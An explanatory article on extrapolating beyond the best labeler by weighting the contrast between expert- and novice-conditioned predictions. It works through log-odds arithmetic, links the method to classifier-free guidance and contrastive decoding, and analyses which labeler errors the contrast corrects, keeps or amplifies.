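# Extrapolating beyond the best labeler by contrasting expert and novice predictions

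## Labelers of unequal skill and the limit set by the best one

Many machine-learning models learn from labels, which are answers attached to questions, such as a diagnosis for a scan or a grade for an essay. A labeler may be a person, a group of people or another model. Labelers differ in skill, and a model that learns to reproduce their answers tends to learn their mistakes too. Extrapolating beyond the best labeler is a proposed way around this. The model learns to predict each labeler's answers. Its user then compares the predictions for a strong labeler and a weak one on the same question, and extends the difference past the strong labeler to estimate what an even better one would answer.

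Suppose a hospital collects answers to medical questions from a class of students, a few dozen general practitioners and one endocrinologist, a specialist in hormones. One question is whether a patient without symptoms who has tested positive for a hormone-producing tumor probably has it. The right answer is no, because the tumor is so rare that most positive results are false alarms. Most students trust the test and say yes. General practitioners say yes less often, and the endocrinologist, who has seen many false alarms, says yes slightly more than half the time on questions of this kind.

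### What a model learns from a source tag

The hospital trains its model on each question together with a source tag, an input that identifies the labeler who produced the answer and that the hospital can set as it likes after training. The simplest tag is a row of zeros with a one in the labeler's place, joined to the rest of the input. *The Whole Is Bigger Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2024) uses this form for people who rate emotion. A more flexible tag is an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for an item and is adjusted during training to improve prediction. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) learns an embedding for every annotator, and *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) learns one for every demographic group.

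Plain words can also serve as tags. *Taken out of context* (2023) used two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of the same chatbots. Other training examples, with no source attached, agreed more often with one of the two, and the trained model learned to repeat the more reliable source's descriptions.

Training penalizes the model more when it gave less probability to the answer the labeler chose. Over many examples, the penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match how often that labeler gives each answer. So the model learns a probability distribution over answers for each labeler and question. With the tag set to "student", it might give 80 percent to yes and 20 percent to no. For a group, part of the spread reflects disagreement among its members. A single specialist has a spread too, partly because the model cannot be sure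 what she would say about a new case and partly because people are inconsistent. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) trained a network to predict the separate opinions of 31 doctors on photographs of the eye. Different doctors agreed with each other 55.4 percent of the time, and a doctor who graded the same photograph twice gave the same grade only 70.7 percent of the time.

Setting the tag to the endocrinologist puts the model in the expert condition, where it copies her errors along with her knowledge because the training penalty doesn't distinguish between them. It also copies her personal habits. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who had explained their judgments about pairs of sentences. From a single explanation, a classifier could identify which of the four had written it 57 percent of the time, compared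 with 25 percent for guessing. From the average of fifty explanations by one person, it was right 96 percent of the time. A faithful imitation of a labeler therefore includes much that has no bearing on whether the labeler is right.

When a prompt asks for a labeler who is not in the data, no training example shows what that person's tag should do. One could write into the prompt that the answer comes from an endocrinologist who is right 99 percent of the time, but this may not work. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested prompts stating that an independent predictor, correct with a given probability, had picked a certain option on a four-choice question. At 25 percent the tip is worthless, and at 0 percent it is evidence against the option. Both models shifted substantially toward the option anyway, and they shifted further at a stated 1 percent than at 5 percent. The experiment tested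 advice in a prompt rather than a tag learned in training, but it suggests that stating an accuracy is a poor way to control skill. The alternative is to define the missing person, called the extrapolated labeler, by a trend among the existing labelers.

### Log-odds and temperature

A trend in probabilities soon runs out of room, since nobody can go from 90 percent to 110. Log-odds have no such limit. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of its alternative, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. They are zero when the chances are even, positive when the answer is the likelier one and negative when it is the less likely one. For the tumor question, with invented figures:

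| Source tag | Probability of "no" (correct) | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| General practitioners | 35% | 0.54 | −0.62 |
| Endocrinologist | 45% | 0.82 | −0.20 |

The step from the general practitioners to the endocrinologist adds 0.42 to the log-odds. Adding 0.42 again to the endocrinologist's log-odds gives +0.22, a probability of 55 percent. The extrapolated labeler prefers the right answer, although none of the three sources in the data does. The contrast is the gap between the predictions for a strong source and a weak one, and the method consists of deciding how far to extend it.

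Changing the sampling temperature could not have produced this result, because it doesn't change which answer ranks first. A language model usually draws its answer at random according to its probabilities, and the temperature is a number that divides the log-odds before the draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 doubles them, so the endocrinologist's −0.20 becomes −0.40 and the probability of "no" falls from 45 to 40 percent. Close to zero, the model always gives its top answer, which in this case is wrong. Lowering the temperature is therefore a form of sharpening, which makes a prediction more confident.

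### Imitation, averaging and extrapolation

Training a model on unequal labelers can serve three aims that are easily confused. The most modest is to imitate the best labeler, which requires only a good source tag but limits the model to the endocrinologist's accuracy. A variant, which Abreu, Zhang and colleagues call skill selection in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), sends each question to whichever labeler knows the subject. The resulting model can outscore every individual labeler across a whole test, but on any one question at least one labeler is as good as the model or better.

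A model can outperform its best labeler by averaging out independent mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that a model which perfectly reproduces the mixture of several equally represented experts never outscores the best of them. At a low temperature, though, the same model in effect takes a majority vote, which can outscore every expert. They trained chess models on games by players rated no higher than a fixed limit. With the temperature near zero, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, but the model limited to 1500 did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, whereas a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated player in more than random mistakes. They call the effect denoising and say it is not evidence that a model could find solutions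 beyond a human expert.

Denoising can work very well when mistakes are scattered. Guan and colleagues changed 80 percent of the labels in a set of handwritten digit images to a random wrong digit, and a small network trained on them misread only 8.23 percent of test images. In a simulation by Abreu and colleagues, a hundred artificial experts each knew a fifth of the facts in a made-up world, and a model trained on their writing answered over 80 percent of questions correctly.

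In the tumor question, by contrast, everybody leans toward the same wrong answer, so a vote among the labelers returns that answer with high confidence. Abreu and colleagues do not rely on voting alone because non-experts often share misconceptions. They also describe models that combine facts from two experts to answer questions that neither expert could. These models go beyond every source by combining knowledge, which does not require a trend in skill.

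*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) is near the border between averaging and extrapolation. It learns one number for each annotator, an expertise between 0 and 1, using only the record of who gave which label. It assumes that each label follows the model's own prediction with probability equal to the annotator's expertise, and is otherwise a uniform random guess. The model's prediction is therefore what an annotator of expertise 1 would say, even if the pool contains no such annotator. On Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had marked as toxic, neutral or healthy, a mid-sized model trained this way reached 73.1 percent accuracy, compared with 70.8 percent when trained on all the raw labels and 66.6 percent when trained on majority votes. Majority voting did worst because half the pool consisted of the workers who agreed least with the true labels.

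Formally this goes beyond the best labeler, but under the assumption of uniform guessing, every annotator with some expertise favors the same answer as the perfect one and gives it less often. Moving to expertise 1 can only make that answer more likely, so it could not turn the endocrinologist's yes into a no. Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested errors that break their assumption. Systematic errors, where each simulated annotator errs in a fixed pattern, were the hardest. With one reliable annotator and two near-random ones, they reduced the mid-sized model's advantage over plain training from 10.5 to 5.1 points.

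Extrapolation in the full sense doesn't require any labeler to be right, even on average, and the labelers may all make the same mistakes. It does require the pull of the wrong answer to weaken as skill rises. Weak labelers are needed to estimate this trend, so the method doesn't try to reduce their influence.

### When nobody can label reliably

Imitation is enough when a good enough specialist is available, and a vote is enough when the labelers err independently. Extrapolation becomes interesting when neither condition holds, as may happen when people have to judge work that none of them can judge well. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) approached the same problem differently, using a small model in place of the fallible human and training a much larger model on its labels. The paper compared the small model's performance with that of the same large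 model trained on true labels, and measured success as the share of this gap that the large model closed when trained on the weak labels, called the "performance gap recovered". On language tasks, a GPT-4 model with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. The share was roughly 10 percent for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and the large models picked up some of the supervisor's errors.

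The work has since advanced on small models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report that two of them spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap on a preference task, while a team of Claude agents recovered 97 percent. When they applied one of the agents' best ideas to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. All these methods rely on what the strong model learned before it saw any weak labels. Contrasting expert and novice predictions instead uses the disagreement between sources of unequal skill, so it needs at least two sources.

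The method works only if continuing in the direction from novice to expert leads toward the truth. In the tumor case it does, because the wrong answer attracts labelers less the more skilled they are. The method fails on a second question from the same hospital, about a patient who is always tired because of poor sleep. General practitioners give the right answer with a probability of 90 percent. The endocrinologist gives it with only 60 percent, because so many of her patients are referred to her with hormone disorders that she is quick to suspect one. The odds of the right answer therefore fall from 9 to 1.5, a factor of six. Another step of the same size lowers them to 0.25, a probability of 20 percent, so the extrapolated labeler would usually get wrong a question that both the general practitioners and the specialist usually get right.

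Here the contrast has enlarged an artifact, a feature that separates experts from novices but is unrelated to correctness. Chen and colleagues build such a contrast on purpose. They train a model to prefer one annotator's response over another's on the same input, while treating both as valid. The model's imitations become easier to recognize as the preferred annotator's, but nothing in the method is meant to make them more correct.

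We can't tell from the model's predictions which of the hospital's two questions is which. Telling them apart requires gold items, which are questions whose true answers someone has established independently of the labelers. For example, Guan and colleagues had three retinal specialists discuss disputed photographs until they agreed.

No published study appears to have trained a model on labeler tags and then extrapolated its predictions beyond the best labeler. The closest work is *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), which proves that a learner will outperform its demonstrator under conditions that depend on how far its inferred reward is from the true one. Evidence on whether moving further in the direction from novice to expert improves predictions therefore has to come from related settings, including test scoring, crowd voting,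 pairs of language models and image generators.

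## How a weight above one combines two predictions

Extending the gap between two predictions takes one line of arithmetic. For every possible answer, the model supplies a log-probability in the expert condition and another in the novice condition, with the tag set to a weak source. The log-probability for the extrapolated labeler is then

log p_w = log p_novice + w (log p_expert − log p_novice) + constant

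The difference in brackets is the contrast, and the weight w sets how far to move along it. A weight of 0 gives the novice's prediction, 1 gives the expert's, and anything above 1 goes beyond the expert's. The constant makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to one. It is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which answer ranks first.

In the tumor question, adding the step from the general practitioners to the endocrinologist twice was the same as using a weight of 2, since −0.62 + 2 × 0.42 = 0.22. The choice of novice matters as much as the weight. Using the students as the novice raises the contrast from 0.42 to 1.19, and the same weight of 2 then gives the right answer a probability of 73 percent instead of 55 percent.

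Without logarithms, the formula multiplies the expert's probability by a correction:

p_w ∝ p_expert × (p_expert / p_novice)^(w − 1)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". It is used here because the results still need rescaling to add up to one. If the expert and the novice give an answer equally often, the correction is 1. If the expert gives it twice as often as the novice, the correction is 2 with a weight of 2, and 4 with a weight of 3.

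### The same weight in different notations

Two lines of research use this formula under other names. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced classifier-free guidance, which contrasts an image generator's prediction given information about what to draw (the conditional prediction) with the same model's prediction without that information (the unconditional prediction). *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to language models by running the model with and without its prompt. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) replaced the unconditional prediction with that of a worse image generator.

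The other line of work is contrastive decoding, which subtracts the predictions of a small language model, the amateur, from those of a large one, the expert. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) proposed it in a paper of that name. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) and *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) each write the formula differently.

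| Work | Formula as written | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
| Sanchez and colleagues | baseline + γ (conditional − baseline) | γ |
| Karras and colleagues | w × strong + (1 − w) × weak | w |
| Ho and Salimans | (1 + g) × conditional − g × unconditional | 1 + g |
| O'Brien and Lewis | (1 + β) × expert − β × amateur | 1 + β |
| Chang and colleagues | expert − (1/T) × amateur | T/(T − 1), up to a temperature |

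A published strength of 1 can therefore mean either no extrapolation, as in Sanchez and colleagues, or a weight of 2, as in Ho and Salimans, who write w for the quantity called g here.

The coefficients in the last row, 1 and −1/T, add up to 1 − 1/T, while those in each of the other rows add up to 1. If T is above 1, dividing them by 1 − 1/T gives T/(T − 1) and −1/(T − 1), which equal w and −(w − 1) for w = T/(T − 1). The version with T is therefore the extrapolated prediction sampled at temperature w, which keeps the ranking of the answers but brings their probabilities closer together. Chang and colleagues derive the same temperature while arguing that the result approximates a much larger language model.

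As T approaches 1, the weight grows without limit, and the expert's probability matters only through its ratio to the novice's. Li and colleagues originally scored words by this ratio alone, and O'Brien and Lewis point out that their own formula approaches it as β grows.

### When the top answer changes

Suppose a question has two answers and both sources favor the same one. Let E be the expert's log-odds for that answer and N the novice's, both positive. The constant cancels, and the extrapolated log-odds are

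wE − (w − 1)N

The top answer flips when the combined log-odds become negative, which happens when the novice's log-odds N are more than w/(w − 1) times the expert's log-odds E. N must exceed 3E at a weight of 1.5, 2E at a weight of 2, and 1.5E at a weight of 3. For a given E and N, the flip occurs at w = N/(N − E).

A flip therefore requires the novice to be more confident than the expert in the expert's favorite. If the novice leans the same way less strongly, or leans the other way, a higher weight only makes that favorite more certain.

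A common misconception might lead novices to give the wrong answer 95 percent of the time and experts 60 percent. The odds of the wrong answer are then 19 for novices and 1.5 for experts, so the log-odds are 2.94 and 0.41. With a weight of 1.5 on the experts, the extrapolated log-odds are 1.5 × 0.41 − 0.5 × 2.94, or about −0.86. This lowers the probability of the wrong answer to 30 percent, so the right answer becomes more likely even though both groups favored the wrong one.

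Suppose novices get an easy fact right 99 percent of the time and experts get it right 95 percent of the time, perhaps because experts are cautious and think of exceptions. The log-odds of the right answer are 4.60 for novices and 2.94 for experts. A weight of 3 combines them into 3 × 2.94 − 2 × 4.60, or about −0.36. The extrapolated labeler therefore gives the right answer only 41 percent of the time, even though both groups almost always get it right.

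| Weight | Misconception: probability of the wrong answer | Easy fact: probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (novice) | 95% | 99% |
| 1 (expert) | 60% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 89% |
| 2 | 11% | 78% |
| 3 | 1% | 41% |

In both columns, the formula lowers the popular answer's probability because experts give that answer less often than novices do. It does not take into account whether the answer is true.

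The combined prediction corrects the misconception at weights above 1.16 and gets the easy fact wrong at weights above 2.78, so any weight in between gets both questions right. Some pairs of questions have no such range. If 70 percent of novices and 65 percent of experts hold some milder misconception, correcting it takes a weight above 3.7, which gets the easy fact wrong. The endocrinologist is right about the tired patient from the first hospital example only 60 percent of the time, and the combined prediction misdiagnoses her at weights above 1.23. To get both her diagnosis and the first misconception right, a single weight must fall between 1.16 and 1.23, where it corrects the misconception only by a small margin.

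The best weight in experiments was also not far above 1. O'Brien and Lewis tested a language model with 65 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the amateur. The large model alone answered 51.0 percent correctly. Accuracy rose to 57.7 percent at a weight of 1.25, then fell to 56.8 at 1.5 and 44.6 at 2. On two tests of factual recall, a weight of 1.5 lowered scores by about two points. The loss of easy facts could explain that decline, but O'Brien and Lewis did not trace its cause.

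### Rare answers and obvious ones

The flip condition holds for any pair of answers, no matter how many others there are, because the constant cancels whenever two answers are compared. But in a vocabulary of thousands of words, some words have tiny probabilities, and the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be very large.

Li and colleagues give an example in which a language model must continue a passage about a person born in Hawaii. The large model gave the nonsensical continuation "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, and the small model gave it 8 in a hundred trillion. The ratio of the two is about 37,500, so ranking words by this ratio alone puts "NetMessage" ahead of the correct "1961". A moderate weight of 1.5 keeps "NetMessage" below one in a million, because the formula multiplies the large model's probability only by the square root of 37,500. A weight of 3 multiplies it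 by the square of 37,500, about 1.4 billion, and "NetMessage" then outranks every word on which the two models agree.

Obvious answers have the opposite problem. After the fragment "unic", both of Li and colleagues' models gave the ending "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the contrast is almost zero and the pure ratio ranks the only sensible ending below bad ones. Chang and colleagues call this tendency "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a simple question point to bees. Both models give "Bees" the highest probability, but the large one also gives some probability to "Invertebrates", while the small one gives that rare word very little. Subtraction then ranks "Invertebrates" first, which is a poor answer because many invertebrates cannot fly.

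Li and colleagues guard against both problems by discarding every word whose probability under the expert is less than a tenth of the top word's. This cutoff removes "NetMessage" and leaves "orn" as the only candidate. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds the same kind of cutoff to guidance in language models and notes that the cutoff departs from the probabilistic interpretation but works well in practice.

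In the two-answer questions, the cutoff preserves the right answer on the easy fact at any weight. The experts' 5 percent for the wrong answer is less than a tenth of their 95 percent for the right one, so only the right one remains. The misconception can still be corrected, since 40 percent is far more than a tenth of 60. But the cutoff doesn't protect the tired patient, because the endocrinologist is as unsure about her as experts are about the misconception. The cutoff keeps the expert's answer wherever the expert is confident, which helps only if confident experts are usually right.

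### A novice who guesses

If the novice guesses uniformly, log p_novice is the same number for every answer and disappears into the constant. What remains is

log p_w = w log p_expert + constant

When the novice guesses uniformly, the result is the expert's prediction at a temperature of 1/w, so extrapolation only sharpens that prediction. Li and colleagues note that, similarly, their method picks the expert's most probable text when the amateur is uniform. Sharpening makes the misconception worse, raising the experts' 60 percent for the wrong answer to 65 percent at a weight of 1.5 and 77 percent at a weight of 3. To correct an error that experts make more often than not, the contrast needs a novice who gives the wrong answer an even higher probability.

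This can happen even if the novice doesn't guess at random. If the novice's log-odds are always half the expert's, for example, the extrapolated log-odds are the expert's multiplied by a constant greater than one, and no answer changes rank. Contrasting the expert with a novice who is just a noisier version of the expert therefore adds nothing that lowering the temperature wouldn't.

Karras and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy generator that places points in a plane, where the true data form a branching shape. The plain model scattered many points outside the shape. Strengthening all its predictions by one factor, which is roughly like lowering the temperature, pulled the points inward but left the outer branches empty. Contrasting the model with a smaller, less trained version of itself gathered the points on the shape, and they still covered all of it. The weaker model had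 the same faults to a greater degree, so comparing the two revealed where the faults were.

Sharpening alone can still outperform every source, as Zhang and colleagues showed with chess models. The models had 50 million parameters each and were trained on human games from the website Lichess, drawn from a collection of about a billion. The training text gave each game's moves and result but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings, so the models had no source tag to contrast strong and weak players. Zhang and colleagues varied only the temperature, from 1.5 down to 0.001. In the formula, a temperature of 0.001 is a weight of 1,000 against a novice who guesses at random.

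Zhang and colleagues rated each model from 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, counting a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. To find out how a low temperature made the weaker models play better than the players they learned from, they had Stockfish evaluate the choices of the model trained on players rated up to 1000 in 100 games. At the low temperature, the model picked Stockfish's preferred move 29.6 percent of the time, compared with 22.6 percent at a temperature of 1. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8 to just under 40 percent. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, as expected if the main benefit is avoiding occasional blunders.

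The model limited to ratings up to 1500 did not surpass its players, which fits the same account. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players in the stronger pool varied less in their moves than those in the weaker pools, so there were fewer scattered mistakes for a majority vote to remove. These positions were mostly openings and endgames, because middlegame positions rarely repeat. Contrasting 1500-rated with 1000-rated play could in principle go further, but this experiment could not test that.

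Abreu and colleagues confirmed in a follow-up with their simulated experts that accuracy depends heavily on the temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model was about as accurate as a single expert, and the large gains appeared only at low temperatures. On questions that need facts from two experts, a model was right 34 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a shortcut based on simple statistics. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it was right over 60 percent of the time.

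### Contrast with the average labeler

The baseline can be a novice or the mixture of all labelers, which a model predicts when it has no source tag. Ho and Salimans train one network to predict both with and without the tag by deleting it from a random share of the training examples. Sanchez and colleagues allow either kind of baseline, since their formula accepts the empty prompt or a "negative prompt" that describes what to move away from.

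Using the mixture gives the contrast a simple meaning. Suppose experts supply a share s of the answers to a certain kind of question. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given answer came from an expert is

P(expert | answer) = s × p_expert / p_mixture

The ratio in the contrast is this probability divided by s, so the extrapolated prediction becomes

p_w ∝ p_mixture × P(expert | answer)^w

The method starts with the answers that labelers in general would give and favors those more likely to have come from an expert. Ho and Salimans call the corresponding quantity for images an implicit classifier, because estimating it doesn't require training a separate model.

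If experts supply 10 percent of the answers to the misconception question, the mixture gives the wrong answer 91.5 percent of the time and the right one 8.5 percent. A right answer has a 47 percent chance of coming from an expert, compared with 7 percent for a wrong answer. With this mixture as the baseline, a weight of 1.5 lowers the probability of the wrong answer to 36 percent, compared with 30 percent when the baseline is an explicit novice. The easy fact still has a probability of 58 percent at a weight of 3.

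In these two cases, the apparent improvement mostly amounts to taking a smaller step, because the mixture contains some expert answers and so lies closer to the expert than the novice does. The weight needed to correct the misconception rises from 1.16 to 1.21, and the weight at which the easy fact fails rises from 2.78 to 3.25. Each threshold's distance above 1 grows by a little over a quarter.

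The mixture makes a bigger difference for rare answers. A probability can't exceed 1, so the ratio p_expert / p_mixture can't exceed 1/s. With a tenth of the data from experts, the cap is 10. If Li and colleagues' two language models had been the expert and the novice in such a mixture, the ratio for "NetMessage" would have fallen from 37,500 to just under 10, and the word's probability would have stayed below one in a million even at a weight of 3. A ratio against an explicit novice has no such limit. *Meta-Learning for Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2021) notes that a plain ratio can become extremely large where its denominator is small.

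Statisticians use the capped ratio because it is easier to estimate from limited data. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011) gives the capped ratio's maximum as r / (sr + 1 − s), where r is the largest value of the plain ratio. In the misconception question, the right answer has the largest plain ratio, 8, and its capped ratio is 4.7. The paper also bounds the variance of an estimate built on the capped ratio, and the bound is tighter when the maximum is lower.

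The plain ratio can still be recovered from the capped one. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) estimates the capped ratio first and then converts it. However, the conversion is sensitive to small errors near the cap. With s at 10 percent, a capped ratio of 9.9 corresponds to a plain ratio of 891, and 9.99 corresponds to 8,991. An error of less than one percent in the model's estimate can therefore change the explicit contrast tenfold, and a weight above 2 magnifies the change further.

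*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for agents that learn from recorded behavior, multiplying the probability of each action by a factor that never falls as actions get better gives results at least as good as the original behavior. For a single question, the same argument works with the expert's answers in place of the recorded behavior. If a better answer is always at least as likely as a worse one to have come from an expert, the mixture form does at least as well as the expert at any weight above 1. The misconception meets this condition, but the easy fact does not.

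Frans and colleagues marked each recorded action 1 if it was at least as good as the average action in that situation and 0 if it was worse. Each action's probability of being marked 1 was therefore either 0 or 1, and raising it to any positive power changes nothing. In theory, every positive weight should have produced the same behavior, but higher weights still improved performance in their experiments. Some of the benefit must have come from ways the trained network departed from the ideal formula. Karras and colleagues describe one such departure in image generators. The unconditional prediction is usually less accurate because it has to cover every kind of image, so contrasting the two predictions also moves the result away from poorly learned images.

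## Which errors the contrast removes, keeps or enlarges

Extrapolation corrects a mistake when experts make the same mistake as novices, but less often. Suppose each labeler errs with probability e and, when wrong, chooses among the wrong answers in the same proportions as everyone else, so labelers differ only in e.

Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and A is true. People who miss A choose B 80 percent of the time and C 20 percent. Novices miss A 90 percent of the time and experts 60 percent.

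| Answer | Novice | Expert | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 10% | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| B | 72% | 48% | 24% | 0% |
| C | 18% | 12% | 6% | 0% |

The last two columns show linear extrapolation of the probabilities rather than of their logarithms. Each step from novice to expert adds 30 percentage points to A and takes 24 from B and 6 from C. At a weight of 3, all the probability is on A, the correct answer, even though the expert prefers B and is usually wrong.

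The general rule follows from a short derivation. Both predictions are mixtures of the truth and one pattern of wrong answers, so any point on the line through them is such a mixture too. Its error rate is

e_w = e_novice − w (e_novice − e_expert)

which reaches zero at w = e_novice / (e_novice − e_expert), here 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. The ranking comes right much earlier, since A overtakes B at a weight of 1.15.

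Extrapolating the log-probabilities gives nearly the same result. The odds of the true answer are 1 to 9 for novices and 2 to 3 for experts, so each unit of weight multiplies the odds by six. At a weight of 3, the odds are 24 to 1, a probability of 96 percent.

In *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models*, Koulischer, Handke and colleagues (2025) derive the straight-line correction for image generators by asking what error each guidance formula would undo. They assume that the learned conditional prediction is a blend of the true one, with share π, and the unconditional one, with share 1 − π. Subtracting the unconditional part recovers the truth. Under this assumption, the expert in the table is one-third truth and two-thirds novice, so the ideal weight is 1/π = 3.

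Classifier-free guidance extrapolates the logarithms of the predictions, so it undoes a blend in which the two predictions are raised to powers and multiplied. Koulischer and colleagues find this kind of blend less realistic. If the truth gives an answer zero probability, a product that includes the truth does too, so an expert of this kind could never give an impossible answer.

### Where to stop

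The ideal weight depends on the absolute error rates, but the contrast contains only their difference. Error rates of 90 and 60 percent produce the same contrast as 40 and 10 percent, or 30 and 0 percent, yet the ideal weights are 3, 1.33 and 1 respectively.

Given the full predictions, one can extend the line from the novice prediction through the expert one until the wrong answers have no probability left. This works if the evidence makes one answer certain, but it overshoots if the evidence leaves doubt. Suppose a patient's file supports a diagnosis with a probability of 70 percent, while novices give it 30 percent and experts 50. A weight of 2 gives the correct 70 percent, but the line can continue to a weight of 3.5, where the diagnosis gets 100 percent. The two predictions alone don't determine which weight is correct.

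In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013), Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues analyze this ambiguity for contaminated samples. One of their examples is a detector that must tell neutrons from gamma rays. Physicists cannot collect a pure sample of either, because neutron sources also emit gamma rays and background neutrons get into the gamma-ray sample. Without further assumptions, many combinations of pure distributions and contamination shares would produce the same two samples. Even swapping the names of the two particles gives another solution.

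The solution is unique if the contamination shares add up to less than 1 and neither pure distribution contains any of the other. Blanchard and colleagues call this solution "maximally denoised" because it assumes as much contamination as the samples allow. For labelers, the pure distributions are the truth and the common pattern of wrong answers. The first condition then means that experts must err less often than novices on the question, which somebody has to know from another source. The second condition fails for the patient with the 70 percent diagnosis, where maximal denoising would give certainty instead of 70 percent.

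Gold items can supply error rates, but only as averages over many questions. Suppose half the questions are hard, like the one in the table, and on the easier half novices err 20 percent of the time and experts 5 percent. The average error rates are then 55 percent for novices and 32.5 percent for experts, which suggests a weight of 2.44. This weight leaves an error of 17 percent on the hard questions and overshoots by the same amount on the easy ones, giving the truth 117 percent. The weight is wrong for every question even though the average error is zero.

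A better rule would raise the weight only where the expert needs correcting. Koulischer and colleagues do this during image generation. Their weight stays near 1 while the unfinished image fits the prompt much better than images in general do, and it rises as that margin shrinks. Complex prompts therefore received more guidance than simple ones without anyone labeling them as complex. The user still has to choose π, the assumed quality of the conditional prediction, so the weight in each case depends on an assumption about absolute error.

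Comparing sources at several skill levels is another way to find the stopping point. Chang and colleagues fit a curve to the probabilities that language models of increasing size assign to each likely next word. The curve flattens out, and the level it approaches is their estimate for an infinitely large model. They then adjust the small model so that the usual subtraction reproduces this estimate. On two tests, a 6.9-billion-parameter model corrected this way predicted the answers about as well as, or better than, a 12-billion-parameter model of the same family.

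In the tumor question, the probability of the right answer rises from 20 to 35 to 45 percent. If the three sources are equally spaced in skill and each gain is two-thirds of the one before, the probability levels off at 65 percent. That estimate depends heavily on both assumptions, and three points are too few to test them.

### Errors that stay, grow or change sign

Real labelers also make mistakes that don't shrink with skill. The extrapolated prediction is w times the expert prediction plus 1 − w times the novice prediction, so any error in it is the same weighted sum of the expert's and novice's errors. Each row below gives the derivation for one kind of error.

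| Kind of error | Novice | Expert | At weight w | At weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens with skill | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.30w | 0 |
| Equal in everyone | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Only in the expert | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05w | 0.15 |
| Only in the novice | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05(w − 1) | −0.10 |

If every doctor in the hospital learned the same outdated threshold from the same textbook, their shared error cancels out of the contrast and remains unchanged in the result. Neither changing the weight nor adding more labelers trained on that textbook reduces it.

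A habit found only in experts grows in proportion to the weight. Examples are the endocrinologist's readiness to suspect hormone disorders and the caution that overturned the judgment on the easy fact at a weight of 3. Neither looks large in the expert's own predictions. A habit that loses the expert 5 points is easy to miss when checking her accuracy, but at a weight of 3 it loses the extrapolated labeler 15.

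A mistake that only the novice makes also does harm, because the formula subtracts an error the expert never had. Chang and colleagues describe how this could happen if two language models learned from different text. If the small model mentions Biden rather than Trump much more often than the large one does, subtracting its predictions pushes the result toward Trump, even in a sentence about who was president after the 2020 election. They recommend a small model from the same family, trained on the same text.

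Koulischer and colleagues similarly say that a weaker image generator used to guide a stronger one should make the same kinds of errors as the stronger one, only larger. When Karras and colleagues tested this by damaging two generators in different ways, guidance no longer helped.

People may often violate the condition, because skill changes which mistakes they make as well as how many. *Quantitatively ranking incorrect responses to multiple-choice questions using item response theory* (2019) starts from the premise that physics students who understand more choose better wrong answers. *Same Test, Better Scores* points out that in puzzles where a series follows three rules, one wrong option may obey two of the rules and another none. Suppose novices choose the truth 10 percent of the time, a crude mistake 80 percent and a near miss 10 percent, while experts choose them 40, 20 and 40 percent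 of the time. At a weight of 1.33, the crude mistake falls to zero and the truth and the near miss each reach 50 percent. A larger weight cannot separate those two, because both rise by the same 30 points from novices to experts.

### Noise in the two predictions

The model's estimates of what each labeler would say also contain random error, from limited data and imperfect training. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the variance of the extrapolated prediction is

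w² × (expert's variance) + (w − 1)² × (novice's variance)

With equal variances, a weight of 3 multiplies the variance by 9 + 4 = 13 and the standard deviation by about 3.6. Estimates typically off by 5 percentage points then give a result typically off by 18. A weight of 1.5 multiplies the standard deviation by only 1.6.

Physicists face the same trade-off in quantum computing. In zero-noise extrapolation, they run a calculation at several deliberately increased noise levels and extrapolate the results to zero noise. *Quantum Error Mitigation* (2022) describes the estimate as a weighted sum of the noisy results, with some weights negative. *Optimization of Richardson extrapolation for quantum error mitigation* (2022) notes that the method cannot lower bias without raising variance.

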